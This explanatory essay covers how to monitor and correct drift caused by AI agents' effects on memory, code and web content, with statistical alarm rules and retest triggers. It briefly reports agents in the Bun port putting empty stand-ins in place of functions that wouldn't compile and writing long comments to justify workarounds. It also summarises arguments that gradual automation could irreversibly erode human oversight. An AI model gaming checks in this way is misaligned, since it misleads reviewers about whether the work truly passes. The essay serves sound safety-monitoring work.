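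Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product. As an outside check, Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This suggests that the port is in everyday use, but doesn't show how well it works.

The port was a planned project rather than drift, but it shows how little warning a monthly check might give. A company could find that AI had written a small share of its code at one check and a large majority at the next.

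On average, the web changes over years. The machine-written share of pages has recently grown by about 8 percentage points a year. But a single new page can affect chatbots' answers much sooner, as when chatbots repeated a journalist's made-up blog post within a day.

How much these speeds matter depends partly on how often developers replace their models. If a leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, the machine-written share of the web would grow by about one percentage point before it is overtaken. Over the same period, agents would have time to port four codebases the size of Bun, and a memory file used ten times a day would go through 490 sessions. Testing at each release might therefore be frequent enough to track changes in the average web page, but it would be far too rare for memory files.

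### How a slow rise escapes notice

Suppose an agent's failure rate is 5% at release and rises by 0.5 points a month, and the developer checks 2,000 randomly chosen cases each month. (These numbers are invented too.) Because of chance, each month's figure varies around the true rate with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points.

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a figure is more than three standard errors from its expected value, which is about 1.46 percentage points here. The failure rate starts at 5% at release and rises by 0.5 points a month, so it passes this threshold in about three months. The chance of an alarm is 63% by the third month and 94% by the fourth.

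Now suppose the developer compares each month with the month before. The expected rise is always 0.5 points. Both months' figures are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is at least 0.69 points, and the chance of an alarm is about 1% in any month. After a year the failure rate has more than doubled, to 11%, and probably none of the monthly comparisons has raised an alarm.

The release figure also has to be precise. The three-month estimate assumes that the developer knows the 5% exactly. If the developer had estimated it from only 2,000 cases, detecting the rise would take about five months.

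A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can catch changes that are too small for any single month to reveal. It keeps a running total of how far each month's rate exceeds the baseline, minus a small allowance for chance:

new total = old total + (this month's rate − 5% − 0.25 points).

If the total would fall below zero, it is reset to zero. Suppose the failure rate jumps once, to 5.5%, and stays there. Each month's measured rate then has only a 3% chance of crossing the three-standard-error line, so that rule would take almost three years on average to detect the change. The running total grows by about 0.25 points a month, so an alarm set at 2.4 points would go off after about ten months. With the steady rise, the total averages 0.25, 1.0, 2.25 and 4.0 points at the end of the first four months. The alarm would go off in the fourth month, no sooner than the simpler rule, so a developer may want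 to run both.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several tests of this kind in simulations of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The most effective test that allowed for feedback checked for overconfident predictions in any group of patients, rather than a fall in average accuracy. Its advantage tended to be larger when the model's decline was small or affected fewer patients.

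Looking at groups could also help detect drift in agents sooner. Suppose the whole rise in the invented example comes from the fifth of tasks with the most machine-written code. The failure rate in those 400 monthly cases then rises by 2.5 points a month and crosses the alarm line, about 3.3 points above the baseline, in two months instead of three. Watching many groups creates more chances for a false alarm, so each group needs a stricter line.

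### Finding out whether the model causes the drift

An alarm doesn't show what caused the drift. The cause matters because retraining may fix drift that came from outside, but if the model is causing it, a retrained model could cause more. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that model updates are likely to cause more drift of this kind, or a different form of it.

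Feedback can also distort the failure rate, since extra care that prevents a predicted return to hospital makes a sound prediction look wrong. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a test that ignored this was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but could be among the slowest in other cases. Code review might have a similar effect. If reviewers fix an agent's mistakes without reporting them, the recorded failure rate could stay level while the reviewers' workload grows.

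Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a detector for drift that a model itself causes. It temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, then reverses it. For example, a lender might approve everyone in one group of applicants and refuse everyone in another for a month, then swap the two. If applications grew each month from the group the lender was approving, the approvals were probably attracting them.

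In simulations, the detector usually detected strong feedback, and it gave false alarms in no more than 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried two standard detectors, ADWIN and DDM. They used ADWIN to monitor the inputs, and it detected all but the weakest feedback when they paired it with a model that caused drift. DDM, which monitors the error rate, missed the drift every time because the feedback didn't increase errors and sometimes reduced them.

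A steady failure rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's surroundings have stayed the same. Conversely, *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) finds that accuracy can fall while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Soundslice's importer is an example. Developers should monitor both inputs and failures.

Once a model has changed its inputs as much as it can, they stop changing and a drift detector has no further change to detect, even though the inputs could be very different from those at release. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that a detector must catch the drift before the inputs stabilize.

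The detector was tested on three real datasets with artificial drift added, because the researchers knew of no real dataset with confirmed drift of this kind. It did well on two but failed on credit-card data, where only 0.172% of the cases belonged to the rarer class. This failure is a serious limit for safety monitoring, which often looks for rare failures.

The detector also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable in many products. Developers can test the effect of an agent's memory less disruptively by switching it on and off in alternating weeks, in randomly chosen projects, and checking whether the failure rate changes with it. This wouldn't work for code, because the agent's earlier changes stay in the repository after it stops writing.

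### When the baseline disappears

All these methods compare the present with some earlier state. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe a test that starts from a set of uncontaminated data. They found that false alarms were too common when this set was small. A developer who starts monitoring after agents have already written much of a project has no uncontaminated set. If the failure rate had risen from 3% to 5% by then, the developer would take 5% as normal.

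Frequent releases can also hide drift if a developer sets a new baseline with each one. A failure rate that climbs by 0.5 points a month rises only 0.8 points in seven weeks, well short of the 1.46-point threshold. The developer would probably miss the drift for the same reason as one who compares each month with the last.

In the 2022 simulations by Feng and colleagues, regular retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, fewer than half the runs raised an alarm, because the retrained model often recovered first. That is good for the patients, but a developer who saw only the steady score wouldn't know that conditions had changed.

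A developer can measure drift by running an old model on current tasks. Suppose last year's model failed on 5% of tasks at its release and fails on 9% of this month's tasks, while the current model fails on 5%. Tracking only each year's newest model would miss the 4-point increase, because the newer model's improvements offset it. The increase could also come from users asking for harder things, so the developer should give the old model some of last year's tasks in this year's surroundings. If it fails on more of them than it did last year, the surroundings are the likely cause.

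Even this comparison becomes less useful over time, because last year's tasks become less typical of what users want and the old model can't handle some new tools. Nobody can observe today's web as it would have been without AI, a limit that also applies to comparisons with held-out users of recommender systems. The developer could still detect further change, but could no longer tell how much had already happened.

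### Whether gradual change can pass the point of correction

Some researchers worry that society could change in steps that each look acceptable. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that institutions will use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure. A police force, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them. He expects people to fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures and adding restrictions. But eventually the systems will become too complex for human reasoning to correct, he argues, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

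He adds that fixing small failures well could leave people without a medium-sized failure to warn them before a large one. A clean incident record is then harder to interpret, because the system could be safe, or people could have repaired only the kinds of failure they could see.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI replaces that work, this reason weakens. Each company still has an incentive to continue, because one that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Meanwhile, the economy could look healthy by the usual measures, such as growth.

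Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the process, it would weaken their means of stopping it. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. The resulting loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible".

One of their mechanisms affects how long people remain able to correct drift. Firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, so those skills could become scarce before the automation is complete. A software company that stopped training junior engineers could repair its agents' code today, but might have few people able to do so in ten years.

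There is also evidence that drift can slow and that people can correct it. By Graphite's count, the machine-written share of new articles has levelled off, though the machine-written share of all pages has not. People also change their tools to prevent repeated errors. Bun was ported to Rust partly because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that Sumner and colleagues had been fixing one by one.

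Some corrections have been quick. During the port, agents began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

Correction can also work over longer periods. Feng and colleagues (2022) tested their method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. A fixed version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a regularly retrained version stayed well calibrated. The model probably didn't cause that drift, so the case is weaker evidence about feedback loops.

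*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption could fail if the loss of human control damaged the companies and institutions that build AI. Progress might then slow and give people time to respond, although the damage could also make responding harder.

The successful corrections don't settle the dispute, because Christiano also expects corrections to work at first. The two sides disagree about whether corrections will become harder. A developer can look for early signs of this by recording how long each serious problem took to fix and whether a person could explain its cause. If similar problems took a week to fix this year and a month next year, that would support the pessimistic view, at least for that product. If fix times stayed the same while the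 share of machine-written code grew, that would count against it. Either result would be only weak evidence about whole economies.

### What a developer can undo

A change that is detected late does less damage if it is easy to reverse. Memory is usually the easiest part of a model's surroundings to reset. A developer can delete a memory file or restore a saved copy in minutes, although they may also have to delete old session records. Some useful notes will be lost, and deleting a wrong note doesn't undo the actions it led to, such as merging faulty code.

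Web pages are harder to correct because they belong to other people. A developer can exclude a site from its search tool or change how the tool ranks pages, which protects its own users within days. The pages stay online for everyone else, including other companies' agents, which may copy them.

Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of programming language was a "one-way decision" for a project like Bun. In the Bun port, agents reversed that decision in 11 days. If rewriting code is now so fast, a company might expect to replace bad code whenever it needs to.

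But the port had advantages that a company might lack. The agents had a working original to copy and a suite of about 60,000 tests, with over a million checks, written in a language that didn't depend on either version. Sumner had written the first version of Bun and could compare old and new code by eye. He says that anyone who understands the original will understand the port, because the agents translated it closely.

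The port still broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, a check in the original code also did some necessary work. Zig ran that check in every build, but Rust removes such checks from release builds, so a feature worked in development builds but failed for some users of the released version. Sumner published the count less than two months after merging the port, so there may be more such faults.

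A codebase that no person understands would be much harder to replace. If agents had written both the program and its tests, and nobody had kept a separate description of what it should do, agents could still rewrite it quickly, but nobody could tell whether the new version was correct. People would first have to work out what the program was for and which of its behaviors customers relied on.

Going back to an old copy also takes more work as time passes. Suppose a team merges 20 changes a week, and one in ten builds on a hidden flaw. After 13 weeks, 26 changes depend on the flaw, and after a year, 104 do. The later the team detects the flaw, the longer it takes to correct. This evidence suggests that code needs more caution than memory, even though memory can change faster.

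### When to test again

A fixed date is too late if agents rewrite a codebase the week after a test. Testing only new model versions misses changes that happen while the model stays the same. A workable rule is to test again when any of these happens:

1. **The surroundings change by a set amount.** The slope from the projected environment can provide the amount. Suppose the success rate falls by 6 points as the machine-written share of the code an agent reads goes from 0 to 100%, and the developer will accept a loss of 1 point. The trigger is then a rise of about 17 points in that share since the last test. If the uncertainty allows a fall of up to 20 points, a cautious trigger is 5 points.
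2. **The outcomes get worse.** Either the three-standard-error rule or the cumulative-sum test raises an alarm, with the release figure as the baseline. The failure count should include mistakes that reviewers repaired.
3. **Someone changes the system.** This could be a new version of the model, the coding tool, the search system or the rules for saving memories. A competitor's major release also counts if its output is likely to reach the model.
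4. **Too much time has passed.** The longest safe gap between full tests is the change time minus the correction time. In the first invented example, with a change time of six months and a one-month fix, that is five months. The developer should use the fastest drift that seems plausible, because this trigger covers whatever the other measurements miss.

Each loop needs its own version of the rule. The figures for memory below are only a starting point:

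| Loop | What to measure | When to test again | What to do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Errors copied or deleted, and how much each rewrite removes | Every 50 sessions, or after a rewrite removes a quarter of the notes | Stop saving notes and restore an older copy |
| Code | Machine-written share of the lines agents read | When the share passes its trigger, and before any very large merge | Pause agents' merges in the affected part |
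| Search | Machine-written share of retrieved pages, and the effective number of sources | When either passes its trigger, or the retriever changes | Exclude suspect sites or go back to the old retriever |

An alarm doesn't have to start a full round of testing. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) treats a drift signal as a reason for further validation or adaptation. It also describes running an updated model beside the live one and switching only after the update passes its checks. For an agent, the next step could be a paired test on the affected kind of task, followed by a chained test if the paired test shows a real gap.

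How much effort to put into checking for drift depends on the product. Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix for choosing a response based on how strongly a model influences its surroundings and how serious the effects would be. A coding agent that writes most of a payment system would need frequent checks, while one that drafts comments for a hobby project could be checked much less often.

If correction would take longer than the change, testing more often won't be enough, and the developer has to slow the change down. A company could let agents merge only as much code as its engineers can review and explain, or require an independent test suite before agents replace a major component. Either rule would reduce the speed that makes agents attractive, so a company under pressure from faster competitors might be reluctant to adopt it.
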